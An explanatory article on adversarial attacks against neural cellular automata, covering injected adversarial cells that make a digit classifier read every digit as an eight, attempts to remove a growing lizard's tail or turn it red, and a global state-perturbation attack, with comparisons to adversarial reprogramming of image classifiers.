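# Adversarial cells that hijack neural cellular automata

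## How a neural cellular automaton works and where it can be attacked

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a state, that all change by the same rule at each step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its close neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life (1970), a cell is either alive or dead and the rule is a short handwritten list of conditions. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) replaces the list with a small neural network, which every cell runs with the same weights. Because the weights are trained, a researcher can start with a desired result, such as a picture, and train the network to produce it. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) did this with small emoji pictures, including a green lizard that later experiments on attacks reused.

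No single cell controls the grid, and the outcome depends on signals passed between neighbours. This makes NCAs convenient for studying hijacking. Researchers add a few cells that follow a different rule, or tamper with the numbers that the ordinary cells hold, and see whether the grid produces a different picture or answer. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, ran both kinds of experiment with biology in mind, where viruses and parasites redirect the bodies they live in. Whether a hijacking works depends a good deal on the details of a single update step.

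### One update step

In the Growing NCA, the version that grows a picture from one cell, a cell's state is a list of 16 numbers. Four are visible and set the cell's red, green, blue and opacity. The other twelve are hidden channels, which don't appear in the picture. Training determines what they carry, and one can think of them as concentrations of signalling chemicals. Mordvintsev said in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) that without them "it just doesn't work". All cells run identical weights, so a cell in the lizard's tail differs from a cell in its head only in its own state and the states around it.

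A step begins with perception. For each of the 16 channels, the cell receives its own value and two differences across its eight neighbours, which makes 48 numbers in all. The horizontal difference is the right-hand column minus the left-hand column, with the middle neighbour counting double. The vertical difference is the bottom row minus the top row, weighted the same way. These are Sobel filters, an old tool for finding edges in images. If a channel is 0.2 all down the left side and 0.6 all down the right, the horizontal difference is (1 + 2 + 1) × 0.4 = 1.6. The eight neighbours hold 128 numbers, but the cell receives only 32 summaries of them, so quite different surroundings can give it the same reading. The reading also doesn't identify which rule a neighbour runs, which gives an attacker an opening.

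The 48 numbers go into a two-layer network: 128 units that set negative values to zero, then a layer that puts out 16 numbers. This comes to 8,192 weights, leaving aside the constant terms. The 16 outputs are changes, and the cell adds them to what it already holds:

new state = old state + m × f(perception)

Here f is the network and m is either 1 or 0, drawn at random for each cell at each step. During training the two values are equally likely, so about half the cells skip any given update. Mordvintsev and colleagues added this randomness because a self-organising system should not need a shared clock. Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that such unpredictability is also one source of the robustness of NCAs, because a rule trained under noise has to include ways to cope with disturbance.

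The last step checks which cells are alive. A cell counts as living if its own opacity, or that of at least one neighbour, exceeds 0.1. Every other cell has all 16 of its numbers set to zero. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), who reviewed the field and rebuilt its main models in *A New Kind of Network?*, run the check before and after the update and keep only the cells that pass both times. A pattern can therefore grow only from its edge. If opacity drops far enough across a patch of cells, the patch disappears, along with everything in its hidden channels. Information moves at most one cell per step, so a signal to a cell thirty places away needs at least thirty steps, and usually more because some updates are skipped.

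### Training a pattern that lasts

Training starts from a seed, a single cell in an otherwise empty grid with its opacity and hidden channels set to 1. The rule runs for a random number of steps. A program then measures how far the visible channels are from the target picture, and gradient descent adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. Because the final picture depends on every step since the seed, the calculation has to run back through all of them, which is slow and takes a lot of memory, as Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026) note in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*. The error depends only on the visible picture, so the cells can develop any encoding in their hidden channels that produces the target. An attacker who wants to control the picture has to learn enough of that encoding to use it.

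Using the simplest version of this training, Mordvintsev and colleagues got rules that reached the target but often failed to hold it. When the rules ran for more steps than in training, some patterns died out, some kept growing, and a few happened to be almost stable. This is expected because training scored the pattern only within a short window, which doesn't constrain what happens afterwards.

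They addressed this by starting training runs from the rule's earlier output. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids, all seeds at first. In each round they drew 32 grids from the pool, replaced the worst with a fresh seed so that the rule would keep the ability to grow from scratch, trained on the batch, and put the results back. The starting grids therefore included half-built and misshapen patterns from early training, and the rule could lower the error only by turning those into lizards too. This makes the target what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, a configuration to which the grid returns from nearby states.

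Some rules trained in this way already regrew parts that the researchers cut off, though others reacted badly to damage. To make regrowth reliable, the team also blanked out a random circle in the three best grids of each batch. Patterns trained on circular damage also recovered from rectangular damage. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that sometimes "you had three eyes", because a system trained against damage to an animal's eyes might grow extra ones.

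Spitznagel and Keuper measured the benefit of training with a pool. They trained one NCA to grow any of five emoji, erased part of the pattern, and calculated how much of the lost picture quality returned. A score of 100% means full recovery, and a negative score means the pattern got worse after the damage. The score was −196% without a pool and 59% with one. Because their training procedure damages only grids from the pool, this comparison can't separate the effect of training on long-run states from the effect of practice with damage. The 59% is also for a variant with learned perception. With the original fixed filters, recovery was 85%, though the picture was less accurate before the damage.

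A rule that returns the grid to a lizard pattern after damage also resists an attacker to some extent. But it was trained on damage that happened once, leaving cells missing or in wrong states, and never on a neighbour that keeps restoring the wrong values during the repair.

### The Digit NCA

The other host in these experiments classifies images instead of growing them. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images, and put a living cell wherever a pixel was brighter than a tenth of the maximum. Every cell in a digit must then identify the digit without access to the whole image. Each cell receives its neighbours' states and can detect missing neighbours. It can also tell up from down, which it needs to distinguish a 6 from a 9, but it has no information about its position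 in the digit.

In the digit-classifying automaton, each cell's state has 20 entries. One holds the brightness of the cell's pixel, which never changes, nine are for communication, and ten hold a score for each possible digit. The cell's answer is the digit with the highest score. The perception filters are learned, and the whole network has fewer than 25,000 parameters. Which cells are alive depends only on the drawing, so no cell can spread or make a neighbour vanish. An attacker can change only the information a neighbour passes on and the answer it gives.

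Partway through a training run, the researchers swapped the digit for another one instead of damaging it. They erased the cells that the new digit lacked and added the missing ones. Cells common to both digits kept their states, which now held the wrong answer. The cells therefore have to keep exchanging signals indefinitely, whereas a rule trained without swaps could work by sending one wave of messages from the edge inwards and back out, after which every cell would stop signalling.

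Randazzo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a 1 that becomes a 7 with the same lower stroke. Nothing changes near the cells low in the stroke, but they must still change their classification, using signals relayed from the top. The lizard's cells never have to do this because their target stays the same. The researchers suspect that this difference makes the Digit NCA more "trusting" of information from far away, but they did not test this hypothesis by, for instance, training a digit host without swaps and attacking that one too.

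The Digit NCA makes mistakes even without an attack, which matters for judging what an attack adds. In the best configuration that Randazzo and colleagues (2020) report, 95.3% of cells gave the right answer after 200 steps, and in 88.1% of digits every cell gave the same answer. An earlier configuration was equally accurate per cell but reached full agreement in only 66.2% of digits. It was trained with cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger scores, so the numbers in the cells grew without limit and the messages never settled. Training towards a score of exactly 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest, with a little random noise added to the updates, fixed most of this. When Spitznagel and Keuper rebuilt the model and swapped the digit after 150 steps, it regained 98 to 99% of its earlier accuracy.

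### States, weights and perception

The behavior of the whole grid depends on the cells' states, the update rule's weights, and how cells perceive one another. Changing any of these can change the outcome. The effect of perception is the easiest to demonstrate. Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated the two Sobel filters by a chosen angle, without changing any weights, and got a lizard rotated by that angle. The two attacks that followed target the states and the weights instead.

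One attack injects adversarial cells, which run a second rule with its own weights, among host cells that run the original rule. The attacker trains only the second rule and leaves the host's weights unchanged. Host cells therefore respond to their surroundings as before, and the adversarial cells can influence them only through their own states. In the digit experiment, making a tenth of the cells adversarial is enough to make the automaton classify other digits as eights. In later experiments, the adversarial cells take over by spreading from a small patch and replacing the host cells.

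The alternative is a global state perturbation, which leaves every cell's rule unchanged. At every step, the attacker multiplies the state of every living cell by the same matrix. This changes each cell's memory directly, whereas an injected cell can only influence it from a neighboring position. Because the matrix is the same everywhere, the attack can treat the tail differently from the head only through differences already present in the cells' states.

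The host's weights don't change in either case. But the attacker needs to know them, at least with current training methods, because gradient descent requires calculating how a change in the attack affects the final picture through the host's network.

### Reprogramming an ordinary network

The idea of making a network do something else without modifying it came from work on image classifiers. An ordinary adversarial example is a picture altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network mislabels it. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) instead tried to make the network perform a different task, chosen by the attacker, on any input the attacker supplied.

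"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" took six networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. To make a network read handwritten digits, it placed a small digit in the middle of a large image and filled the surrounding frame with a learned pattern, the "adversarial program". The first ten ImageNet categories stood for the ten digits, regardless of what the categories meant. Gradient descent then adjusted only the frame's pixels until the network's answer matched the digit. The same frame worked for every digit. On digits not used to fit the frame, the six networks scored between 95.0 and 97.5%. They also counted squares almost perfectly and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 59 to 69% accuracy.

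This could not work on a purely linear network, because its output is the sum of one part that depends on the digit and another that depends on the frame. The frame can push all answers towards some category but cannot change how the network handles the digit. For the two to interact, the network needs nonlinear layers. The NCA update rule has one, which sets negative values to zero, so a signal from one neighbour can change how a cell responds to the others.

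Adversarial training, the usual defence, includes adversarial examples in the training data, but a network trained this way was just as easy to reprogram as its unprotected twin (both reached 97.5% on digits). Shuffling the pixels of the digits, so that they no longer resembled anything in a photograph, made hardly any difference. Networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram. Five of the six got between 10 and 45% on digits, although the sixth reached 93%. Trained weights seem to be what makes a network reusable by someone else, but the sixth network is a reason for caution, and Elsayed and colleagues could not say whether random networks lack the ability or are merely hard to optimise against. The technique has since found legitimate uses. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a survey, groups it with prompt tuning and in-context learning as ways of adapting a trained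 model without changing its weights.

### When the attacker is a neighbour

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) singled out recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input, as a particularly interesting next target for reprogramming. An NCA is a recurrent network, and Randazzo and colleagues (2021) name the 2018 paper as their main inspiration. They use the word "reprogramming" a little more loosely, though. In the original sense, the network computes a new function of whatever the attacker feeds it. Making every digit read as an eight is closer to what the 2018 paper calls a targeted attack, because the answer no longer depends on the input. In both papers, the attacked network's weights stay fixed.

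The attacker computes the frame around a digit once, and its pixels stay the same whatever the network does. An adversarial cell instead follows a rule that updates its state at every step in response to the states of the host cells around it. Training therefore has to find a rule that works across many situations, including those where the host has begun to repair itself. The rule also has to work wherever the cell is, because the researchers scattered the adversarial cells at random.

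The classifier processes the frame and the digit together, whereas an adversarial cell directly affects only the eight cells next to it. It can affect more distant cells only if host cells pass its false signal along under their own unaltered rule. A host whose cells give little weight to relayed signals should therefore be harder to influence.

An attack on a classifier that answers once ends with that answer, but the cells of an NCA keep updating, and their training pulls them towards the right lizard or digit at every step. When Randazzo and colleagues (2021) removed the adversarial cells from a digit after 200 steps, most digits returned to the correct answer, though some stayed wrong. The adversarial cells therefore had to keep signalling to hold the false answer in most digits.

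## A tenth of the cells makes every digit read as an eight

The first attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* aimed to make all the cells in the Digit NCA classify every digit as an eight. The researchers froze this host model, which they had built the year before, and trained a second rule to run in a tenth of its cells.

### Training the second rule

The adversarial rule is a network with the same architecture as the host's, so both work on the same 20-number state and can run on one grid. It starts from random weights and is trained much like the host's, except that the correct answer is eight for every digit. In each training batch, each pixel has a 10% chance of running the adversarial rule and otherwise runs the host's.

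An adversarial cell can easily label itself an eight, but adversarial cells make up only a tenth of the digit. To reduce the error further, their rule has to change the labels of host cells. The training program therefore calculates how each adversarial weight affects the neighbours' scores for eight through the host network.

Because the draw is random, the number of adversarial cells varies between digits. A digit with 120 living cells gets 12 on average, and usually between 6 and 18. Training therefore covers a range of numbers, but almost never includes a digit of that size with a single adversarial cell.

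Training converged in as few as 2,000 steps, about a hundredth of what the host had needed. The researchers call the task "remarkably simple to optimize" without saying why. One likely reason is that the host already has most of the abilities the attack requires, since it can represent the answer "eight" in a cell's state and pass evidence from one end of a digit to the other. The adversarial rule can use both abilities, and it doesn't have to recognise the digit because its answer is always the same. A rule that turned 3s into 5s and left other digits alone would have to identify the digit first. That might take much longer to train, but the researchers did not try it.

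### How the false answer spreads

An adversarial cell can change everything in its state except the brightness of its pixel, so host cells always receive true information about the drawing immediately around them. Adversarial cells can send false information only through the communication entries or the digit scores, both of which neighbours read. The host's training measured error only on the ten scores. If the adversarial training did the same, the adversarial rule could put any values in the communication entries, including some that host cells rarely produce. The article doesn't analyse which entries the trained rule uses.

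Suppose the cells of a 3 have settled on the right answer, and then one cell in the upper curve starts running the adversarial rule. It reads its surroundings, computes an update with its own weights, and changes its state. At the next step, its neighbours read that new state. Their weights and pixels haven't changed, but their readings have, so the host network computes different updates for them. Training has shaped the adversarial cell's states so that these updates raise the host cells' scores for eight and also change what those cells pass on.

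The next cells along the stroke may have no adversarial neighbours, but they read those altered host states. The signals they receive can look just like those they would get if someone had redrawn the top of the digit, and the host's training rewarded cells for changing their answer in that situation. So they change it, their own neighbours read the new states, and the false answer spreads along the stroke. A cell that has switched then receives signals for "eight" from both sides, which probably helps keep it from switching back.

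If cells skip about half of their updates, as they do in the Growing NCA, a signal needs around 80 steps to cross a stroke 40 cells long. The researchers left the adversarial cells in place for 200 steps, so the false answer had time to reach the far end of most digits. In the few MNIST digits drawn in two separate pieces, a piece without an adversarial cell should keep its answer, because the dead cells in the gap don't update and can't pass the signal on.

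The true brightness values give the host limited protection. A cell on the lower curve of a 3 receives a small patch of curved stroke that could also belong to an 8. The main evidence against an 8 is at the open ends of the 3, which a well-formed 8 doesn't have. Eight may therefore be an easier target than most, since its loops share pieces with 0, 3, 6 and 9, but this is a guess because the researchers tried no other target.

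### One cell in a hundred

Although they trained the rule with a 10% share of adversarial cells, the researchers found that the deception often still worked with only 1%. These two shares differ a great deal in how many host cells the attacker touches directly. If each cell is adversarial with probability p, independently of the others, a host cell with n living neighbours has at least one adversarial neighbour with probability

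1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A host cell with eight living neighbours has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of having at least one adversarial neighbour when 10% of cells are adversarial, and an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) when 1% are. The chance is lower for a cell at the edge of a stroke, which has fewer living neighbours. The same formula, with 24 in place of 8, gives the chance that a host cell deep inside a thick stroke has an adversarial cell within a distance of two.

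| Living cells in range | At least one adversarial, 10% share | At least one adversarial, 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (edge of a stroke) | 41% | 5% |
| 8 (inside a stroke) | 57% | 8% |
| 24 (within two cells, thick stroke) | 92% | 21% |

When 10% of the cells are adversarial, more than half of the host cells inside a stroke receive the adversarial signal directly, and many of the rest are only one cell further away, so the attack could succeed with very little relaying. At 1%, at least about 92% of host cells have no adversarial neighbour. If these cells still output "eight", other host cells must have passed the false signal to them. In a digit with 120 living cells, 1% is roughly one cell. It touches at most eight others, so the attack can reach the remaining 111 only through signals passed on by host cells.

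The 1% result is therefore better evidence of how the host behaves than the 10% result. With a tenth of the cells, each adversarial cell might simply overwhelm the few cells next to it. A single cell can't do that to a whole digit, so the host must be amplifying the error. The researchers suggested that a growing lizard resists injected cells much better because digit cells are too "trusting" of distant information, and the 1% result fits that explanation. The result is also a little surprising, because the adversarial rule was hardly ever trained on cells acting alone.

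### Removing the adversarial cells

The researchers tested whether the false consensus would outlast the cells that caused it. They let the host run alone for 200 steps, added the adversarial cells, and removed them after another 200 steps. Most digits, but not all, then corrected themselves.

The drawing didn't change during the attack, so each host cell still received the correct brightness values for its own patch, and together the cells could work out the digit again. The digit swaps in their training had prepared them to abandon a wrong answer. But a swap also changes the drawing and adds new cells that don't yet hold an answer. After a completely successful attack, the drawing is unchanged and every cell holds the answer "eight", so no cell is closer than the others to recovering the right answer.

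*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* reports that the updates in a well-trained host shrink to small values as the cells approach agreement. The recoveries suggest that this usually doesn't happen when the cells agree on a false answer. Once the adversarial signal stops, the host network keeps updating the cells until they return to the right digit. An attacker can hold the cells away from their resting state but, for most digits, can't create a new resting state at the wrong answer.

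The digits that stay wrong are harder to interpret. Some drawings may have two stable states, so that the cells stay on "eight" once they reach it. The host's behaviour without an attack gives this idea some support, because it often switched back and forth between two labels on unusual versions of 1 and 9. When the researchers drew a shape that joined an 8 to a 9, parts of each digit got the correct label but the answer kept oscillating. If a drawing only weakly favours one label, a temporary disturbance could leave the cells on another. Alternatively, the adversarial cells may drive the hidden numbers to values that did not occur in training and that the host's updates cannot return to normal.

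Some of these digits may also have been wrong without the attack. In the version of the host that Spitznagel and Keuper rebuilt, 97 to 98% of cells were right just before a swap and 96.4% were right 300 steps after it, so a few percent of cells are normally wrong even with plenty of time and no attack. "Most recover, but not all" is therefore compatible with a good deal of lasting damage or with none. To measure lasting damage, one would have to count the digits that were right at step 200 and still wrong long after step 400, and compare that count with the number that go wrong over the same period without an attack.

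### Examples without a success rate

The article demonstrates the attack on sample digits but gives no success rate. In its interactive demo, readers can draw a digit, place adversarial cells by hand and see how readily the answer changes, but the demo doesn't produce figures either. "Often" and "most" could mean that the attack at 1% works on 60% of digits or on 95%.

Calculating the attack's success rate would take some care. About a tenth of the digits in MNIST are already eights, so the attack has nothing to change in them. If each cell has a 1% chance of being adversarial, about 30% of digits with 120 living cells contain no adversarial cells, so including them would understate the attack's strength. It would also require choosing how many cells must classify the digit as an eight before the attack counts as a success. Requiring all of them would be strict, because even the best version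 of the host reaches full agreement on only 88% of digits without an attack.

The method for reading the digit's answer also matters. In the original experiments each cell gives its own answer, so the attack has to change the host cells. Spitznagel and Keuper instead average each score over the whole digit and take the highest average, which would let an attacker change the result without changing any host cell. Suppose 119 host cells each have a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for eight, and one adversarial cell sets its own score for eight to 200. Eight then has the highest average. Spitznagel and Keuper did not attack their version, but averaging looks riskier than reading each cell's answer separately, unless the program limits how large a score can be.

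The attack may also not work as well when the target is one of the other nine digits. The host favours some labels over others. When the researchers drew a shape that combined a 3 with a 5, the host tended to label it a 3. Pushing the host towards 5 might therefore be harder on some drawings than pushing it towards 3. This question has some importance beyond this model, because later work on agreement among cells refers back to it. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (Singh, 2026), for instance, cites analyses of the digit consensus's stability and robustness to attack. On robustness, the digit experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a few cells can, and often do, redirect this host to an eight.

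### An attack through the input image

The digit experiment changes the rule in some of the cells and leaves the drawing alone. A year earlier, *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2020) had instead changed the image, with the same rule in every cell. Its NCA segments photographs of cats and dogs, with each cell labelling one pixel as pet, background or the boundary between them. Each cell reads the colours and states in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and in most of the experiments the grid runs for 40 steps to produce its labels.

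Sandler and colleagues took one photograph, cut out the animal along its outline, and filled the hole with plain grey. They then used DeepDream, a technique that adjusts an image step by step to strengthen a chosen response in a network. By changing only the grey area, they found a pattern that made the NCA label that area as pet, although the altered image plainly contains no animal. The labels of some unaltered pixels outside the outline also changed.

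This could be the same kind of relay as in the digits, with cells in the grey area responding to a misleading image and cells further out responding to the resulting changes in state. But the effect may also spread without a relay. In most of their experiments, Sandler and colleagues keep training stable by rescaling the cells' states using statistics from the whole image, so a change in one region can affect distant cells directly. In the digit host, cells interact only with their immediate neighbours, so the 1% result is much clearer evidence of relaying.

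The pattern in the image attack covers an area as large as the animal and is made for a single photograph, so the attacker has to compute a new one for the next picture. The adversarial rule for digits needs only a few scattered cells and works on many drawings, but the attacker has to get those cells inside the grid, which isn't necessary when altering an image. As with the digits, the evidence is an illustration, in this case of one image.

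Sandler and colleagues did not test whether restoring the original photograph removes the false labels, but it probably would. The NCA in this attack has a gate that lets a cell replace its state with random noise, and in other tests this gate allowed the NCA to relabel the grid each time the picture changed. A false label that depends on the altered image should therefore disappear when the original is restored, much as "eight" disappears from most digits when the adversarial cells stop signalling.

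## Hostile cells at fixed positions inside a growing lizard

After the digit attack, Randazzo and colleagues (2021) tried the same method on a Growing NCA whose rule grows a green lizard and repairs it after damage. They froze this rule and trained a second one to run in some of the cells. These adversarial cells stay at fixed positions and can't turn their neighbours into copies of themselves.

The researchers chose two targets, a lizard without a tail and a red lizard, which require quite different things of the host cells.

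### Removing the tail

A pattern can grow only from its edge, so the tail has to grow outwards from its base. If the host cells at the base stop extending the pattern, no tail forms and there are no cells further out for the attacker to influence. Host cells already stop growth all along the lizard's outline, so the adversarial rule only has to give the cells at the base of the tail the kind of signals that edge cells normally receive.

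During training, each cell inside the target picture had a 10% chance of being adversarial. The researchers allowed none outside it, so when the target was the tailless lizard, the tail contained no adversarial cells. An adversarial cell there could have reduced the error simply by making itself transparent, whereas under this restriction any change in the tail has to come from host cells.

The trained rule sometimes removed the tail and sometimes only shortened it, and in some runs the pattern became unstable. The researchers showed six runs of the same rule, each with the adversarial cells in different random positions. Training took many more steps than in the digit experiment, and they judged the result worse.

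Placement could explain much of the variation. Suppose 15 cells around the base control whether the tail grows (the real number is unknown). If each has a 10% chance of being adversarial, there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of them is, in which case the attack depends on signals relayed through host cells. But cells also skip updates at random, so two runs with the same placement could end differently. Six runs are too few to separate the two effects, which would require repeating each placement many times.

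### Turning the lizard red

To turn the lizard red, the attacker has to produce a new response in cells across most of the body, whereas at the base of the tail it could trigger an existing response in the wrong place. The original picture has no red areas. It does have white markings on the back, and white on a screen combines red, green and blue at full strength, so the host can raise a cell's red value. But training never rewarded it for doing so while keeping green and blue low.

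| Target | Share of adversarial cells | Average adversarial neighbours out of eight, inside the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tail | 10% | 0.8 | Tail removed, tail shortened, or pattern unstable |
| Red | 10% | 0.8 | Host cells unaffected |
| Red | 20–30% | 1.6–2.4 | Pattern unstable |
| Red | 60% | 4.8 | Red early in growth, unstable in longer runs |

The attack failed completely at 10%, so the host might have been unable to produce red at all. To find out, the researchers increased the share of adversarial cells until an attack worked, at 60%. The instability at 20 to 30% suggests that the adversarial cells could disturb the pattern at those shares but not hold it in a new form.

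Even when 60% of the cells were adversarial, the red lizard broke down in runs longer than those used in training, much as patterns grown with the simplest rules of Mordvintsev and colleagues did. The adversarial cells also have to counteract the other 40% throughout the run, because those cells still follow a rule trained to restore a green lizard.

### Red host cells at step 500

When 60% of the cells are adversarial, the lizard can look red even if every host cell stays green. The researchers therefore paused their video at step 500 and hid the adversarial cells. A few of the remaining host cells were red, which they took as proof that the adversarial cells had made their neighbours turn red where needed.

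This is good evidence that the frozen host rule can produce red. An adversarial cell can't write to a neighbour's state, so the red in a host cell must come from the host network's updates. The attack was therefore possible in principle. The same researchers also got a red lizard from this host by changing the states of all its cells.

The check is much weaker evidence of how strong the attack is. A handful is a small part of the 40% of cells that run the host rule, and the article doesn't give a count or a measure of how red they were. Much of the visible red must come from adversarial cells that coloured themselves. If training scored the whole picture, as it did for the original host, the adversarial rule could match most of the target without influencing any host cells.

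The red host cells could all be responding to direct contact with adversarial cells, so they also don't show that the signal travelled. When 60% of cells are adversarial, 99.9% of host cells with eight living neighbours (1 − 0.4⁸) touch at least one adversarial cell, and about 59% touch five or more. The digit attack at 1%, where most host cells had no adversarial neighbour, is much better evidence that host cells relay the signal.

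A single frame also can't show whether the red host cells stayed red. A fuller test would track the average colour of the host cells at every step and compare it with the average in a run without adversarial cells.

### Why the lizard resists better than the digits

The researchers hypothesize that the difference comes from training. The digit cells had to revise their answers using information relayed from distant cells, whereas the lizard's cells only ever had to build a lizard. If so, a collective whose members must always be ready to change their answer is easier to deceive.

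This is plausible given how the two hosts were trained. The lizard's cells were rewarded for returning to one picture from many kinds of damaged or misshapen states, so any signal pointing to a different picture was an error to correct. In the digit host's training, signals that contradicted the current answer were often right, because the digit had just changed.

The lizard's cells do respond to change, though. When part of the body disappears, cells at the cut have to start growing again. They readily change their states, but always towards the same picture. Since both hosts have to respond to change, the hypothesis has to be about how readily their cells adopt a different outcome.

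The most serious alternative explanation is that the lizard targets were harder. The digit host already labels about a tenth of its drawings as eights, and an attack succeeds in a cell as soon as eight has the highest of the ten scores. A red lizard requires the right colour and opacity in every cell, in a combination the host never learned. The lizard experiments show that the target matters, because with 10% adversarial cells the lizard sometimes lost its tail but never turned red. The host was the same in both cases, so its readiness to change can't explain the difference. To test the effect of difficulty on the digit host, one could train adversarial cells to make the left half of every digit read as a 3 and the right half as a 5. If that attack also needed a majority of adversarial cells, much of the digit host's apparent susceptibility would be due to the easy target.

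The lizard host's training in self-repair may also have protected it, because the host keeps correcting the errors that an adversarial cell causes. But most digits recovered once the adversarial cells were gone, so the digit host repairs itself too, and self-repair alone doesn't distinguish the two hosts, although the lizard's may be stronger.

Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) later hijacked the lizard with adversarial cells that spread and replace the host, in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*. *Changing static properties*, a page of videos from that work, shows such cells producing both the red and the tailless lizard in a host trained to persist. They can remove the tail even when they start as a random 1% of the cells. Because these cells can multiply, their success doesn't show whether a host with less repair training could also be hijacked by cells that stay in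 place.

The ban on adversarial cells in the tail is a weaker explanation. It may well account for some of the shortened tails, since signals from the body had to pass through host cells to reach the tip. But the red target has the same outline as the original lizard, so adversarial cells could be anywhere, including the tail, and the attack still failed completely when 10% of the cells were adversarial.

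The hosts also differ in how their cells perceive neighbours, though the researchers don't discuss this as an explanation. A lizard cell receives only differences between opposite sides of its neighbourhood. If the cells directly to its left and right are adversarial and hold the same state, their contributions cancel, as if both held zeros. A cell surrounded by uniform red similarly receives no direct information about that red. The digit host learned its perception filters, so its signals need not cancel in this way. An attacker can avoid the cancellation by giving cells different states, but this makes the rule harder to learn.

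To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the network, perception filters and attack the same and vary only the host's training. They could train one lizard host to always keep its shape and another to turn into a butterfly when a signal reaches a single cell. Training each with and without damage would give four hosts. The attack would then aim for a tailless lizard, which none of the four had learned to grow, with 10% adversarial cells and none in the tail. If readiness to change matters more, the hosts that learned to become butterflies should lose their tails more often, with or without damage training. If repair matters more, the hosts without damage training should be easier to attack. Similar results for all four would point to the target or to perception.

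### Hosts trained on several patterns

The researchers also suspected that a Growing NCA trained on a variety of patterns would be easier to hijack, but they didn't test this. Some later experiments are relevant to this guess, although they don't use adversarial cells.

The closest evidence comes from *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (Stovold, 2023). Stovold trained a single NCA to grow 16 versions of a green gecko, one for each combination of present and missing legs. Four numbers in the seed cell specified the legs. Stovold then grew geckos with all four legs and erased one or two legs from each. The NCA repaired the damage within 40 to 50 steps, but often produced a different version from the original. Its cells apparently hadn't kept the seed's instructions and were using the gecko's current shape to determine what to build.

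This suggests that if a host can also grow a version without a particular leg, an attacker may only have to remove that leg once, and the host's repair process will then maintain the change. The lizard host has no stable tailless form, so an attacker has to keep suppressing the tail.

Another of Stovold's NCAs learned to grow hearts and geckos in three colours. When it ran past the 200 steps used in training, some patterns fell apart, while others sprouted a different figure or turned into one. Without any attack, a blue heart grew a green heart and then became red. This fits the guess that a host that has learned several patterns is easier to redirect. But Stovold trained this NCA without a pool of earlier outputs, and single-pattern hosts trained that way are often unstable too.

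Stovold also trained a fully grown gecko to switch between green and red when one cell received a signal for one step. It kept responding to repeated signals, up to 28 in an informal test. By contrast, the red lizard attack needed 60% of the cells to keep signalling, and the colour still didn't last. The experiment shows how little input a colour change can require, but the gecko's rule had been trained to respond to that signal. It doesn't show that an attacker could find such a signal in a host without that training.

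Several other systems build in this kind of control. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) trained an NCA together with an encoder that supplies a goal to its cells, whereas the lizard host was already frozen when the attack began. In *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) trained an NCA to outline 15 anatomical structures in medical scans, using a list of numbers called a task vector to specify which one. They then searched for vectors that would make the trained NCA outline six new structures without changing its weights. On a measure of overlap where 100% is perfect, it averaged 60.4% on the new structures and 84.5% on those it was trained on.

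The result on new structures is relevant to hijacking because the researchers got useful behaviour that the NCA hadn't been trained to produce. But every cell receives the task vector, which directly changes the network's internal calculations at each update. An adversarial cell has much less access, since it can affect only what its neighbours perceive.

In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) trained a shared network to produce 120 emoji patterns, with a separate weight adjustment for each. They then learned further small adjustments that stretched or shrank a blue fish, and the same adjustments also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher. Because this method changes the weights in every cell, the result isn't evidence that a few adversarial cells could do the same.

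The gecko experiment also suggests that the digit host may be weak for a reason other than how heavily its cells rely on distant signals. A host trained on several outcomes may have several stable states, in which case an attacker only has to push it from one to another. Stovold's 16-gecko NCA would be a good way to test this. Some adversarial cells could be trained to produce a gecko missing a leg, which the NCA learned to grow, and others to produce one missing its tail, which the NCA didn't learn to grow. If the leg were much easier to remove than the tail, the range of outcomes the host had learned would matter more than a general tendency to change.

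## One matrix applied to the state of every cell

Injected cells rarely produced the picture the attacker wanted. The third experiment in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* instead uses a global state perturbation, in which one trained matrix multiplies the 16-number state of every living cell at every step. The researchers compare it to a chemical taken internally, which reaches the whole organism rather than one spot.

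### Multiplying instead of adding

A 16 × 16 matrix replaces each of a cell's 16 numbers, or channels, with a weighted sum of all 16. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves the state unchanged. If one diagonal entry drops to 0.9, the matching channel loses a tenth of its value at each step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% would remain if the host did not restore it. Entries off the diagonal mix channels, so the matrix can also suppress or amplify a combination, such as the difference between two channels.

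A simpler attack would add the same 16 numbers to every state at each step. The researchers rejected this because an attacker often wants to bring a value to zero, and adding a constant does that only if it happens to cancel the host's own update exactly at zero. Otherwise the value grows without bound, since nothing in the host limits it. In practice the researchers kept all values between −3 and 3 to keep the model stable, so adding a constant would have pushed values only to that limit.

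The argument against addition still holds, because the same numbers have to work for every cell. If a hidden channel holds 0.4 in one tail cell and 0.9 in another, subtracting 0.4 from both leaves 0 and 0.5, whereas repeated halving brings both towards zero.

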